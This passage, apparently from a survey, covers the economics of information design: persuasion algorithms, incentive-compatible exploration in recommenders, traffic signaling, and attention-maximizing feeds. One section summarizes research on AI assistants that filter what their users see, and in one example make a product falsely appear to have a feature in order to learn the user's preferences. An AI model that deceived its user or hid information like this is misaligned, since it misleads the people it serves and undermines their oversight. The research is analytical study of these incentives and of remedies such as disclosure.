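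The hardness result concerns problems with many states. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reports that, apart from degenerate cases, a fast exact method exists when the number of states is fixed, and that most other work lets the policy violate obedience slightly. The algorithm in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) allows such violations. It checks a finite grid of beliefs, and at each belief it counts users who clearly gain from buying as buyers, users who clearly lose as non-buyers, and nearly indifferent users as whichever suits the platform. A linear program then sets how often to induce each belief.

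### Learning how much users will accept

All of this assumes that the platform knows how much a bad product hurts the user, which a new app doesn't. Feng and colleagues study a platform that has to learn this over T rounds, with a new user in each. Their main example is a short-video app that earns 1 whenever someone watches. In each round the platform can announce a new policy, and the user then sees a message and watches or skips the video. The platform learns only how she responded to the message she got, not how she would have responded to another.

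The platform measures its performance by *Stackelberg regret*, which is T times the payoff of the best policy for known preferences, minus what the platform expects to earn. The regret is called "Stackelberg" because the comparison lets users respond to that best policy instead of holding their past choices fixed.

In the basic version, the platform knows how users rank the states but not how strongly they feel about them. It can then consider only policies that recommend a total share u of all items, starting with the best. Users follow the recommendations if u is at most the optimum and reject all of them if u is higher, so the platform only needs to learn the optimal u. To test a value of u, it keeps the policy in place until it has made a recommendation, then checks whether the user follows it. One response is enough because all users are alike in this model.

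Mistakes in the two directions have very different costs. If u is slightly too high, the platform sells nothing, and if u is slightly too low, it loses only a few sales. The algorithm therefore approaches the optimum from below. In the three-grade shop, where the optimum is 0.525, it would go as follows:

1. The platform tests u = 0.5. Users obey, so the optimum lies between 0.5 and 1. Had they refused, it would have halved u until they obeyed.
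2. It goes up by 0.25 to 0.75, and users refuse.
3. It returns to 0.5 and goes up by 0.0625, and users refuse again.
4. It returns to 0.5 and goes up in steps of about 0.004. Users obey six times and refuse at 0.527.

After ten tests, the platform knows that the optimum lies between 0.523 and 0.527. Relative to the current safe level, the steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/8, 1/128 and 1/32,768, and each is half the square of the one before. The platform stops when the remaining gap is below 1/T. It loses a bounded number of sales at each step size, and the number of step sizes grows like log log T, so regret does too. In base 2, log log T is 3.3 for a thousand users and 4.9 for a billion.

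Feng and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate, even with more than two messages. Their proof adapts a result about a seller who posts prices to identical buyers without knowing what they would pay. The seller faces the same imbalance between asking too much and too little. If the platform also doesn't know how users rank the m states, trying out the possible rankings multiplies the bound by m × 2^(m−1), which is 12 for three states and more than 10 million for twenty. For large m, they offer another algorithm, whose regret grows polynomially in m and in log T.

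The platform learns only how far it can go before users stop following its advice, not what their preferences are. At u = 0.5 it recommends no bad products and users gain 0.05 on average. This gain disappears as the search approaches 0.525. It is less certain how quickly a real platform could reach that point, because the model's users are identical and know each new policy. Feng and colleagues leave users with differing tastes to future work.

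### A user who comes back

Each user in that model appears once, so she has no reason to refuse a recommendation that is good enough. A user who returns every day might refuse it to make the platform believe that she needs better evidence. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies such a user. One of its examples is a company that sells access to a language model and charges by the token. The company earns money only if the customer proceeds with a request. It privately estimates whether the model can handle the request, and then either encourages him to proceed or admits that it probably can't help.

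The company knows both sides' payoffs and the true frequency of each state. The only thing it doesn't know is the customer's prior, which may be wrong. To learn this prior, it varies how often it says "proceed" when its confidence is low. In an invented example, the customer gains 1 if the request succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. High confidence guarantees success, low confidence guarantees failure, and the company always says "proceed" when its confidence is high. If he obeys when the company also says "proceed" in half of the low-confidence cases, his prior for success is at least one third. If he doesn't obey when it says "proceed" in all of them, his prior is below one half. Further tests narrow the range.

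To discourage the user from misleading it, the company records his response to the test message and then keeps the policy fixed for m more periods, ignoring what he does. He discounts the future by a factor γ per period, so if his payoffs are between 0 and 1, a deception can gain him at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.05 for m = 50 and 0.0002 for m = 100. He may still deceive the company when he is almost indifferent, but then its estimate is only slightly off.

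Even a small error matters, though, because an optimal policy usually leaves the customer exactly indifferent between following the recommendation and ignoring it, so a customer slightly more pessimistic than estimated would ignore it. The company therefore makes each recommendation a little more convincing than its estimate requires. Its regret grows like log² T, with one factor of log T from the number of tests and another from the delays between them. The same rate holds against a tougher benchmark, in which the company knows the prior and can threaten to withhold all information forever after a single refusal. Li and Lin prove that if the customer doesn't discount the future at all, no algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to T, so patience gives a user some protection.

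The guarantee that the sender's information can't hurt the receiver on average also fails if her prior is wrong. Suppose users of the three-grade shop believe that 30 percent of products are good, 30 percent middling and 40 percent bad, when the true shares are still 20, 30 and 50. The platform can then recommend 18.75 percent of the bad products instead of 5 percent, and sales rise to 594 per 1,000 products. Users expect to break even but lose 137.5 in total, so they would be better off without any recommendations.

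### When users know something the platform doesn't

Users may also have facts that the platform lacks. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) models a navigation app that has current traffic data and local drivers who know the roads, including which ones are dangerous. Drivers choose between two routes, one with a payoff of 0 and the other with a payoff of xθ + z. Both sides have the trip's details x, only the app has the congestion term z, and only the drivers know θ, which describes the roads. The app records which route each driver takes but not how the trip went. Unlike the shop's objective, the app's is to maximize its users' payoffs.

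If the app only names the route it estimates to be better, it soon stops learning. Once its estimate of θ is fairly good, drivers almost always follow the recommendation, because the app's knowledge of traffic outweighs its remaining errors about the roads. The app can correct those errors only when drivers deviate. Komiyama and Noda show that the chance of an informative choice shrinks exponentially as the app's range of uncertainty about θ narrows. The drivers' total loss, compared with always taking the better route, therefore grows almost in proportion to their number.

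The app can solve the problem by adding a third message, which tells the driver that the two routes look about equally good and lets him choose. His choice shows whether the app's estimate of θ is too high or too low, and the range of uncertainty shrinks geometrically. The total loss stays below a constant however many drivers there are, and in one simulation it was 99 percent lower than with two messages. Two messages were enough for the video platform because it deliberately tests how far users will follow its recommendations, so they eventually refuse. An app that only recommends the better route gets too few refusals to learn from.

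### When advice changes the next state

In these models, a purchase today has no effect on the products or the market tomorrow. *Sequential Information Design* (2022) introduced *Markov persuasion processes*, which allow for such effects. Each step begins in some situation, such as how many customers a shop has. The sender alone observes a random outcome, such as the quality of today's product, and makes a recommendation. A receiver acts on it, and her action affects both sides' payoffs and the next situation. *Markov Persuasion Processes* (2024) describes a sender who faces a stream of receivers and cares about the total payoff over time, while each receiver cares only about her own immediate payoff.

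The obedience constraints therefore stay the same, and only the sender's objective changes, to include each action's effect on later payoffs. Suppose that every bad sale in the three-grade shop drives away customers who would have brought in 1.5 in future commissions. A bad sale is then worth −0.5 to the platform, so it recommends only good and middling products. It makes 500 sales per 1,000 products, and users gain 0.05 on average instead of nothing. The platform still exploits users' trust wherever that is profitable, which no longer includes selling them bad products.

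In its review of earlier work, *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) reports that a linear program finds the optimal policy in polynomial time if receivers are shortsighted, even when the process never ends. It also reports an algorithm for a sender who has to learn about the environment, with regret that grows like √T over T episodes. This sender learns far more slowly than the one in the video model. Ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 for a million episodes, while log log T is about 4.

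The receiver may also be a learning program. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) train a sender and a receiver together by trial and error, each for its own reward. Early in training, the sender's messages are close to random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender can no longer influence it. Messages that recommend a specific action make this worse because the receiver can only follow or disregard them, and a few bad recommendations lead it to disregard them all.

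Lin and colleagues therefore drop the rule of one message per action and relax the obedience constraints so that the sender can learn under them. Because the sender's reward depends on what the receiver does after reading a message, their *signaling gradient* adds a term for how a change in the messages changes the receiver's choices. Standard methods omit this term and adjust a message like any other action, according to the reward that followed, which biases the sender's estimate of how to improve. Lin and colleagues report that their method works in a game about recommendation letters and in one where the agents move toward goals on a map.

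## A recommender that withholds information for its users' benefit

A sender who has exactly the receiver's payoff discloses everything. An app built only to benefit its users might not, because it serves many users and each of them chooses for herself. It can sometimes raise their total payoff by telling some of them less than it knows.

### Getting someone to try the other option

Suppose an app recommends restaurants A and B to users who arrive one at a time. With probability 0.8, A is worth 0.7 to every user; otherwise it is worth 0. B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to every user. A single visit reveals a restaurant's value, but only the app sees the result. A's expected value is 0.56 and B's is 0.5, so the first user picks A.

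If the app publishes a result of 0, the second user tries B. If it publishes 0.7, she and everyone after her prefer a sure 0.7 to B's average of 0.5, so nobody ever tries B, even though it has a 50% chance of yielding 1.

Now suppose the app keeps the result to itself. It recommends B to the second user whenever A failed, and with probability x when A paid 0.7. If she reads "try B", there are two possible reasons. Either A failed (probability 0.2) and she gains 0.5 by going to B, or A paid 0.7 (probability 0.8x) and she loses 0.2. She complies if

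0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8x × 0.2 ≥ 0,

which means that x can be at most 0.1/0.16, or 62.5 percent. This is the obedience constraint again. At the limit she reads "try B" 70 percent of the time, and A paid 0.7 in 50 of those 70 points, so she expects 0.5 from either restaurant.

Once she has tried B, the app can recommend the better restaurant to everyone else. If A pays 0.7, later users get 1 when B is good and 0.7 when it isn't, an average of 0.85. In the 30 percent of cases where A paid 0.7 and the second user didn't try B, the app can send the third user there. She complies because "try B" may also mean that the app already knows B is better. That possibility is worth 0.175 to her, and the risk of being the explorer costs her only 0.06. The average payoffs are:

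| User | App publishes results | App hides results |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.675 |
| Fourth and later | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The loss falls on the second user, who does no worse than if the app didn't exist but misses the 0.10 she would have gained from seeing the first user's result. After four users, the group as a whole is already ahead.

Even though the app is benevolent, she is protected only if it commits to its recommendation policy. When A has paid 0.7 and many users are still to come, the app could raise the total payoff by sending her to B every time. If it did so while she still believed the 62.5 percent figure, she would comply and average 0.5, less than she could get by ignoring the recommendation.

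Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, introduced this problem and solved it for two options whose payoffs can take a continuous range of values. The best policy uses a series of rising thresholds. The second user tries B if A's payoff is below the first threshold, the third user tries it if A's payoff is between the first and the second, and so on. The worst results for A come first because users give up the least by trying B in those cases. In one of their examples, A's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and B's anywhere from −5 to 5. With published results, the second user tries B only if A's payoff was 0 or less, which happens one time in six. With hidden results, the app can send her to B whenever A's payoff was 1 or less, which happens one time in three, because A's average over that range is 0, the same as B's.

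Kremer and colleagues also prove that the number of users who might have to explore has a fixed upper bound, however many users there are. The expected loss from exploring adds up to the difference between the two options' averages, 0.06 in the restaurant example, and each user from the third on will accept at least some fixed part of it. Compared with a planner who could order people to explore, the average loss per user therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T for T users. Exploration is worthwhile only if enough later users benefit from it. When A gives 0.7, a user who tries B loses 0.2 on average and each later user gains 0.15, so at least two more people must come.

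The method fails if A can never turn out worse than B's average. If A's reward were always at least 0.5, each user would know that everyone before her had chosen A and that the app had no bad news about it, so "try B" would not persuade her. The method works best on users who don't know their place in line. Someone who is equally likely to be the second user or the thousandth wants whatever is best for the average user. That is also the app's objective, so the app can explore as freely as if users had to follow its recommendations. Drivers may know only whether they are traveling before, during or after rush hour, so they fall between users who know their exact place and users who know nothing about it.

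The navigation app Waze faces this problem in practice. Kremer and colleagues report that a Waze cofounder admitted the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. They note that Waze must be careful about how often it "sacrifices" drivers in this way.

### Many options and unreliable results

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) allows for more than two options and for random payoffs, so one bad dinner doesn't prove that a restaurant is bad. Its basic technique is to hide one exploring user among many who get the option that currently looks best.

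In the restaurant example, after the first visit to A, the app takes the next L users and picks one at random as the explorer, whom it sends to B regardless of A's result. It sends the others to B only if A failed. A user who reads "try B" doesn't know whether she is the explorer, who loses 0.06 on average, or one of the others, who gain 0.5 because A has failed. Two users are enough to make the recommendation worth following. If B were worth 1 only a tenth of the time, the app would need 24 users.

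With m options, Mansour and colleagues keep the regret (the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option) below

c_P + c₀ × min((m/Δ) log T, √(mT log T)).

Here Δ is the gap between the best and the second-best option, c₀ is a constant, and c_P depends only on the users' prior. Without c_P, this is about the regret that the best methods achieve when users always follow recommendations. The need to persuade users therefore doesn't change how regret grows with the number of users. It adds a fixed amount of regret at the start, which can be very large and in some examples grows exponentially with the number of options. Kremer and colleagues had a preliminary result for random payoffs, with regret of order T^(2/3). For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is ten times the regret of the later method, which drops weak options early.

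Mansour and colleagues describe the arrangement as fair because no user can expect less than she would get by following her prior. They suggest medical trials as an application, since patients may refuse an untested treatment and hope that others will test it. People who run trials already try to keep interim results from patients and doctors so that neither group starts to favor the treatment that is ahead. The second user's loss looks more serious here, because a patient who knew the interim results might well choose a different treatment.

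The same technique works for a planner whose interests differ from the users', such as a vendor who favors expensive products. So a user can't infer from the secrecy alone that the app is exploring for everyone's benefit.

### Traffic reports that leave something out

Drivers directly slow each other down. The noisy traffic reports that Kamenica mentions can reduce congestion even when every driver is fully rational. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) shows that suitable signaling policies can do this when road conditions are uncertain.

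Suppose a main road always takes 60 minutes. A shortcut takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. On half of all days, an accident adds 120 minutes to the shortcut, and only the app can detect it.

If the app reports accidents honestly, everyone takes the main road on accident days. On clear days drivers switch to the shortcut until all of them are on it, and it is then no faster than the main road. The trip takes 60 minutes on both kinds of day. Without any information the shortcut isn't worth the risk, so everyone takes the main road, and the trip again takes 60 minutes.

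Suppose instead that on clear days the app privately sends a random half of the drivers to the shortcut and the rest to the main road. On accident days it sends everyone to the main road. A driver told to take the main road infers that the chance of an accident is two thirds. The shortcut would take her 120 minutes with an accident and 30 without, an average of 90, so she complies. The average trip now takes 52.5 minutes. Unlike the second restaurant user, no driver is made worse off. Those on the main road take 60 minutes, as they would under full disclosure, and those on the shortcut take 30.

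This works only because the messages are private. If all drivers share one belief, they fill the shortcut until they expect it to be as slow as the main road, so the trip takes 60 minutes whatever the app announces. On other road networks, a public message can help. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2024) studies drivers who don't know how many others are on the road. It proves that full disclosure is the best policy for all travel-time functions and all probabilities if and only if the network is *series-parallel*, meaning it can be built by joining roads end to end or side by side. A connecting road between two parallel routes breaks this condition.

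Drivers may also disagree with the app about how common accidents are. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) ask when drivers will still comply if their priors differ from the planner's by up to a given distance. In the example, a driver complies as long as she thinks accidents happen on at least 20 percent of days. If she thinks they happen on only 10 percent, then after reading "main road" she would expect the shortcut to take about 46 minutes, and would take it instead.

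Drivers will follow one policy however much their priors differ from the planner's. For each state, the planner recommends the split of traffic that fully informed drivers would produce on their own, so no driver would want to deviate even if she knew the state. In the example, though, this policy eliminates the whole gain and returns the trip to 60 minutes. Hu and Ferguson prove more generally that demanding more robustness never shortens the best achievable travel time. If the planner can't recommend those splits, perhaps because a road can't take the traffic, there may be no robust policy. In one of their examples, the planner can recommend only the first of two roads, and a driver even slightly more pessimistic about that road than the planner won't take it.

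Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, are more optimistic. They propose a policy of partly revealing recommendations that maximizes a group's welfare, and show in theory that it is robust to several well-documented departures from risk-neutral, Bayesian and selfish behavior.

### An assistant with the same goals as its user

In the restaurant and traffic examples, the app withholds information from one user for the sake of others. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) considers a single person and a single assistant with identical payoffs. In an *assistance game*, only the person knows what she wants, and the assistant has to find out while helping her. In a partially observable assistance game, neither sees the whole state of the world.

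The assistant *interferes* with her observations if it takes an action that leaves her with less information than she would have had under another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff. One observation contains less information than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce it from the other by deleting parts or adding noise.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in some of these games every optimal pair of policies includes interference. In their example, a person asks her computer which versions of a software package she can install. Only some of the available versions will work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list, so it should remove those that won't work. If two of six available versions work, she would pick a working one from the unfiltered list only a third of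 the time. She doesn't need to know about the filtering, since she does equally well by taking the list at face value.

Either of two conditions removes this incentive. If the assistant observes nothing that the person doesn't, some optimal policy always avoids interference. The same is true if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages, because it can then show the full list and mark the working versions. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages are fully unlimited in practice, since reading them takes time and people may misunderstand them.

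They also prove that interference is never necessary if one judges the assistant's whole policy rather than its individual actions. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work learns more from the short list than from the full one. In Bayesian persuasion, too, one judges the whole policy.

A different incentive arises when the assistant needs to learn her preferences. Suppose she chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between one with a strong graphics processor and one without. If neither of today's computers has a strong graphics processor, her choice doesn't reveal whether she values one. The assistant can find out by making one of them appear to have it. Unlike an omission, this is a false display, and it would mislead anyone who took it at face value. The incentive disappears if she can tell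 the assistant her preferences, or if she plays optimally, which might mean choosing today's computer according to a code that conveys them. Emmons and colleagues find such a code implausible. To rule out both this incentive and the one in the software example, they assume that she and the assistant can send each other messages.

The third incentive comes from human error and requires no private information on either side. Emmons and colleagues use the *Boltzmann* model, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. In one example, the person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting has a payoff of 0, and the better one has a payoff of 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact payoffs, while a short summary identifies only the better setting.

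With β = 1, the summary leads her to compare 4 with 0, and she picks the better setting 98 percent of the time. The manual sometimes leads her to compare 1 with 0, when she is right only 73 percent of the time. She averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should give her the summary. But with β = 0.1, the manual gives the higher average, 2.60 compared with 2.39, because knowing that 7 is at stake helps an error-prone person avoid the most serious mistakes. An assistant therefore can't conclude from human error alone that less information is better.

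Interference can also keep the person from using what she knows. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products, each with one attribute that only the person sees and another that the assistant may see, and let the assistant hide products. If the assistant has no private information, each hidden product lowers the average payoff. The more it knows, the more useful hiding becomes. When the person chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four of the five products and so make the choice itself, even if it knows less than she does.

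### Why full disclosure can still be best for a biased person

*Inform and Persuade* (Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about a benevolent expert who advises a biased person choosing between a safe and a risky option. The person either neglects something that matters or updates her beliefs incorrectly. If the bias is moderate, some information can be worse than none, but full disclosure is still optimal.

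*Inform and persuade*, a draft from January 2026, gives the example of a drug that prevents relapses of malaria but can destroy the red blood cells of patients with an enzyme deficiency. The doctor can order a fairly accurate test or a very accurate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 patients have the deficiency. The drug is worth 1 to a patient without it and −9 to a patient with it, but patients underestimate the harm and treat it as −3. They therefore take the drug whenever they think the risk is at most 25 percent, although the correct cutoff is 10 percent.

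Without a test, all the patients decline the drug, and the total is 0. Suppose the less accurate test clears 75 patients, 15 of whom have the deficiency. Their risk is 20 percent, so all 75 take the drug, and the total is 60 − 135 = −75. A perfect test clears only the 70 patients whom the drug will help, so the total is +70.

The graph of v̂ shows why the perfect test is best. The true value of each choice is again a straight line in the belief. Whatever a biased patient chooses, the doctor's payoff is at most the higher of these two lines, which is never above the line joining the payoffs at the two certain beliefs. Full disclosure reaches that joining line as long as patients choose correctly once they are certain.

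This argument doesn't carry over to the restaurant app, because a user who is certain that A's payoff is 0.7 chooses A even when the app's objective requires someone to try B. Similarly, a driver who is certain that the shortcut is clear takes it and slows everyone else down. Unlike the malaria patient, the person choosing a command setting still makes mistakes when she knows both payoffs exactly. In the software example, the assistant can't fully disclose what it knows, and removing entries is the closest it can get. The assistant with the two computers lacks information that only the person has, so telling her more can't solve its problem.

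These differences affect what a remedy can achieve. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they are interfering and let users override the interference. For the software list, this would do no harm, and an assistant that can explain its choices has no need to hide anything. In the restaurant app, a button that revealed A's result would stop the second user from trying B whenever that result was 0.7.

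## A feed that maximizes attention

An app can also withhold information to keep its users waiting for it. A feed funded by advertisements makes money from the time a user spends looking at the screen before she decides, whatever her decision. She leaves if it answers her question right away, but she won't open it if she expects it never to answer. Hébert and Zhong (2022) ask in *Engagement Maximization* what such a platform should show a rational user, and when.

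### Thirty minutes for one answer

Suppose a user is deciding whether to buy a sleep supplement and thinks it has a 30 percent chance of working for her. Her payoff is 1 if she decides correctly and 0 if she doesn't. If she decides now, she won't buy it, and her expected payoff is 0.7. If she knew whether it would work, her payoff would be 1. Each minute on the platform lowers her payoff by 0.01, which is the value of her time minus any enjoyment she gets from the feed.

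The platform knows the answer. Each minute, it reveals the answer with probability 1/30 and otherwise shows her posts that tell her nothing about it. Another minute therefore gives her a 1/30 chance of gaining 0.3, which is worth 0.01, the same as a minute of her time. She is indifferent between staying and leaving, and by the usual convention she stays. The time she has already spent makes no difference, because the chance of an answer in the next minute is always the same. On average, she waits 30 minutes, gives up time worth 0.30 to gain 0.30, and ends up with 0.7, the same as she would have without the platform.

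No policy can hold her longer on average. She can always leave at the start with 0.7, so she opens the feed only if

expected accuracy when she stops − 0.01 × expected minutes ≥ 0.7

Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the expected time can't exceed 30 minutes. In general, the limit is the value of full information divided by the cost per minute. The platform reaches it only if it eventually tells the user everything, since she would wait less for a poorer answer. She ends up with no net gain, like the judge who received weak evidence from the prosecutor, because the wait cancels out the value of the feed's perfect evidence.

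### A user who can absorb only so much

In Hébert and Zhong's main model, the user can process information only at a limited rate. They measure information by how much it reduces uncertainty, which can be measured by Shannon's entropy, for example, and cap the expected reduction per minute. The platform can therefore send frequent vague signals or rare precise ones, but not frequent precise ones. Within this limit, it can move the user's beliefs in any way that satisfies Bayes plausibility at every moment.

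Let G be the expected improvement in her decision, I the expected amount of information she processes before she stops, κ the cost of a minute, and χ the most she can process in a minute. She needs at least I/χ minutes, so she takes part only if

G ≥ κ × I/χ

The platform earns money in proportion to I. If G were larger than the right-hand side, the platform could raise I by making its signals slightly more precise and rarer, and she would still take part. The two sides are therefore equal at the optimum, and she has no net gain. This argument assumes that reaching certainty would take her more time than it is worth. Otherwise, the platform might run out of information to give her while she still had a net gain.

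Hébert and Zhong give an example with two equally likely states, in which a right choice adds 1 to the user's payoff, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each unit of time subtracts 2. If she could design the signals herself, she would make them right 73 percent of the time, wait 0.11 units on average, and come out 0.24 ahead. With signals that are right 91.6 percent of the time, she waits 0.40 units and comes out only 0.02 ahead. At about 92.4 percent, her gain is zero and she waits almost four times as long as she would choose to. Skimming doesn't help her, because she would spend the same time and learn less.

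The best feed for the platform therefore consists mostly of irrelevant posts, with an occasional *decisive* one that settles the question at once. The user would prefer a stream of brief, somewhat relevant posts. If she initially leans one way, the platform can also send *suspensive* signals, which leave her less certain and so make an answer more valuable to her.

Hébert and Zhong connect these results to sensational content and "rabbit holes", because users end up with more extreme beliefs than they would have chosen to acquire. In this model, though, extreme beliefs are also more accurate. Users lose time, but the model doesn't explain why a feed would misinform them.

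The result depends on the platform's ability to change her mind in one large step. If there were only two states and her belief had to move continuously, she would stop as soon as further information wasn't worth her time. The platform could then do no better than the policy she would choose for herself, and she would keep the whole gain.

The result also depends on whether the platform earns from her attention or charges her money. A platform that charged money would want to supply the signals she values most, and in the example it could charge up to 0.24 for them. She might still gain nothing, but she wouldn't waste any time.

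### Which waiting times are possible

In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) study a user with no processing limit and a platform that may value some minutes more than others. They work out every pattern of stopping times that information can produce, and show that the platform can achieve any of them with one kind of policy. At each moment, the platform either gives the user the full answer or leaves her with a belief set in advance for that moment. These beliefs are chosen so that the answer never becomes less valuable to her as she waits.

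This is because any policy can be changed in two ways without changing when users stop. First, the feed can give users the full answer in place of whatever made them stop, which makes waiting more attractive. Second, it can treat all the users who would have continued alike, leaving them with the average of their beliefs. This makes them less sure of what to do, so stopping becomes less attractive.

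Such a policy must meet two conditions. At every moment, the full answer must be valuable enough to users to justify the expected remaining wait. And for each state, the number of users still waiting can never rise, because nobody joins.

In the supplement example, the answer is worth the most, 0.5, to a user whose belief is 50 percent, so the platform can never make anyone expect to wait more than another 50 minutes. It can immediately tell 40 users out of 100 that the supplement won't work for them. The supplement would work for 30 of the remaining 60, so they are at exactly 50 percent and will wait 50 minutes on average. The prosecutor had the same prior and divided his defendants in the same way. The average wait across all 100 users is 30 minutes. The platform couldn't reach that average by answering half its users immediately and holding the rest for an hour, because those held would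 expect to wait more than 50 minutes.

Which pattern is best depends on how advertising revenue grows with time:

- If each minute earns less than the one before, the platform should give everyone the answer at exactly minute 30.
- If each minute earns more than the one before, it should spread the stopping times as widely as possible. It divides the users as above, and then reveals the answer to the remaining 60 at a rate of 1/50 per minute.
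- If users respond to advertising only after a while and later tire of it, it should reveal the answer at that constant rate up to some point, and then make everyone who is left wait a final 50 minutes.

Users gain nothing on average in any of these cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the general solution to advertisements that users can't skip. At the end of each one, the user either gets what she came for or sees another advertisement. Continuing is still worthwhile for her because she can't recover the time she has already spent, though she may wish she had never started.

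### Why the platform keeps its promise

A user who waits for an answer due at minute 30 relies on the platform's promise to deliver it. But at minute 30, the platform would rather make her wait another 30 minutes, and if she foresees this, she won't wait at all. The constant-rate policy avoids this problem because, as Hébert and Zhong point out, it gives her the least she will accept at every moment, so the platform can't gain by revising it later.

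Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the platform can modify any optimal policy so that it never wants to revise the policy later, without changing when users stop or what they do. In the 30-minute case, the platform can release information gradually, so that the user's chance of a wrong decision starts at 30 percent and falls by one percentage point a minute. After 20 minutes she is 90 percent sure one way or the other. The rest of the answer is then worth 0.1 to her, exactly as much as the ten remaining minutes of her time. If the platform tried to hold her longer, she would leave, and it can't take back what she has learned.

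This removes the need for commitment over time, but the platform still needs some commitment. When the random draw requires the platform to give her an answer, it would prefer to show her another post, but both models assume that it can't.

Whether the platform knows the answer before it chooses its policy also matters less here than in ordinary persuasion. Hébert and Zhong argue that the platform would never want its choice to reveal the answer, because a user who thought she knew it would leave.

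### When the platform also earns from her decision

Suppose the platform earns 1 for every supplement it sells, in addition to its advertising revenue. To sell the supplement to people it won't help, the platform has to give users less accurate information, which they won't wait as long for. If it sends a single message after T minutes, the message must raise accuracy by at least T percentage points. Out of 100 users, it can then sell to the 30 whom the supplement helps and to at most 30 − T others. It makes 60 sales with an immediate message and 30 with a full answer after half an hour, so each minute of waiting reduces sales by one.

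If a minute of one user's attention always earns more than 0.01, the platform should therefore maximize attention and let her make the right decision. If it always earns less, the platform should use the prosecutor's policy as soon as possible. If the first ten minutes earn more and later ones less, it should send one message after ten minutes and make 50 sales. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that with two states, two actions and additive revenues, there is always an optimal policy that either only captures attention or sends a single persuasive message at a fixed time, so the platform gains nothing from alternating between the two.

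*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) lets the sender's payoff depend on the state, the action and the stopping time in any combination. The solution is again a concavification, but of a payoff that includes a time-varying term for keeping the receiver willing to wait. In *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026), a shopping platform earns money per click and decides how much each product page discloses. The effect on shoppers' welfare changes when the platform also earns commissions.

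### Users who stay longer than they want to

Many people feel that they stay on a feed longer than they want to, though a rational user never would, given what she knows at the time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain this feeling with a model in which the platform means well but misunderstands its users.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and, whenever an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, whether to continue. They count only the reflective self's payoff as the user's welfare.

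Each item is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes is worth W. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. An item tempts the impulsive self with probability p, which the model calls *moreishness*. She wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and then consumes another p/(1 − p), which gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

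net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The next table uses invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 9/10 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 28 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the last two rows apart. If it assumes long sessions mean users are happy, it may keep making its content moreish to a greater degree. Engagement then rises steadily until p exceeds 10/11, when the reflective self stops opening the app and sessions drop from 15 items to none.

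Engagement can mislead a platform even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the most engagement is worse for users than some other content, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. A series of long instructional videos does the second when one short video would have been enough. Hébert and Zhong's platform does something similar on purpose. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, engagement is a good guide to what users want.

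### How to tell the explanations apart

Evidence that users gain little from a platform doesn't favor either explanation, since the conflicted user's gain also falls to zero when engagement is highest. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Both models fit the finding that people were no less happy. It is harder to explain why some were happier, because both kinds of user know what a visit is worth on average and would stay away if it were negative. One possible explanation is that users overestimate the value of what they will learn, which Hébert and Zhong's mathematics allows. Another, mentioned by Kleinberg and colleagues, is that posts reach people through other apps, so they never decide to open the feed.

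Surveys of satisfaction after each session can help reveal an inner conflict, but a decline with session length isn't enough to show one. In the 30-minute example, even a rational user gains 0.2 if she gets her answer after 10 minutes and loses 0.3 if she waits an hour. Satisfaction that first rises with session length and then falls suggests a conflicted user. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of valuable but moreish content, and a feed that reveals one answer at a constant rate can't produce it.

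They also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time they actually spend. A rational user may regret an hour that turned out badly, but her forecasts are right on average, so a persistent gap is evidence of inner conflict.

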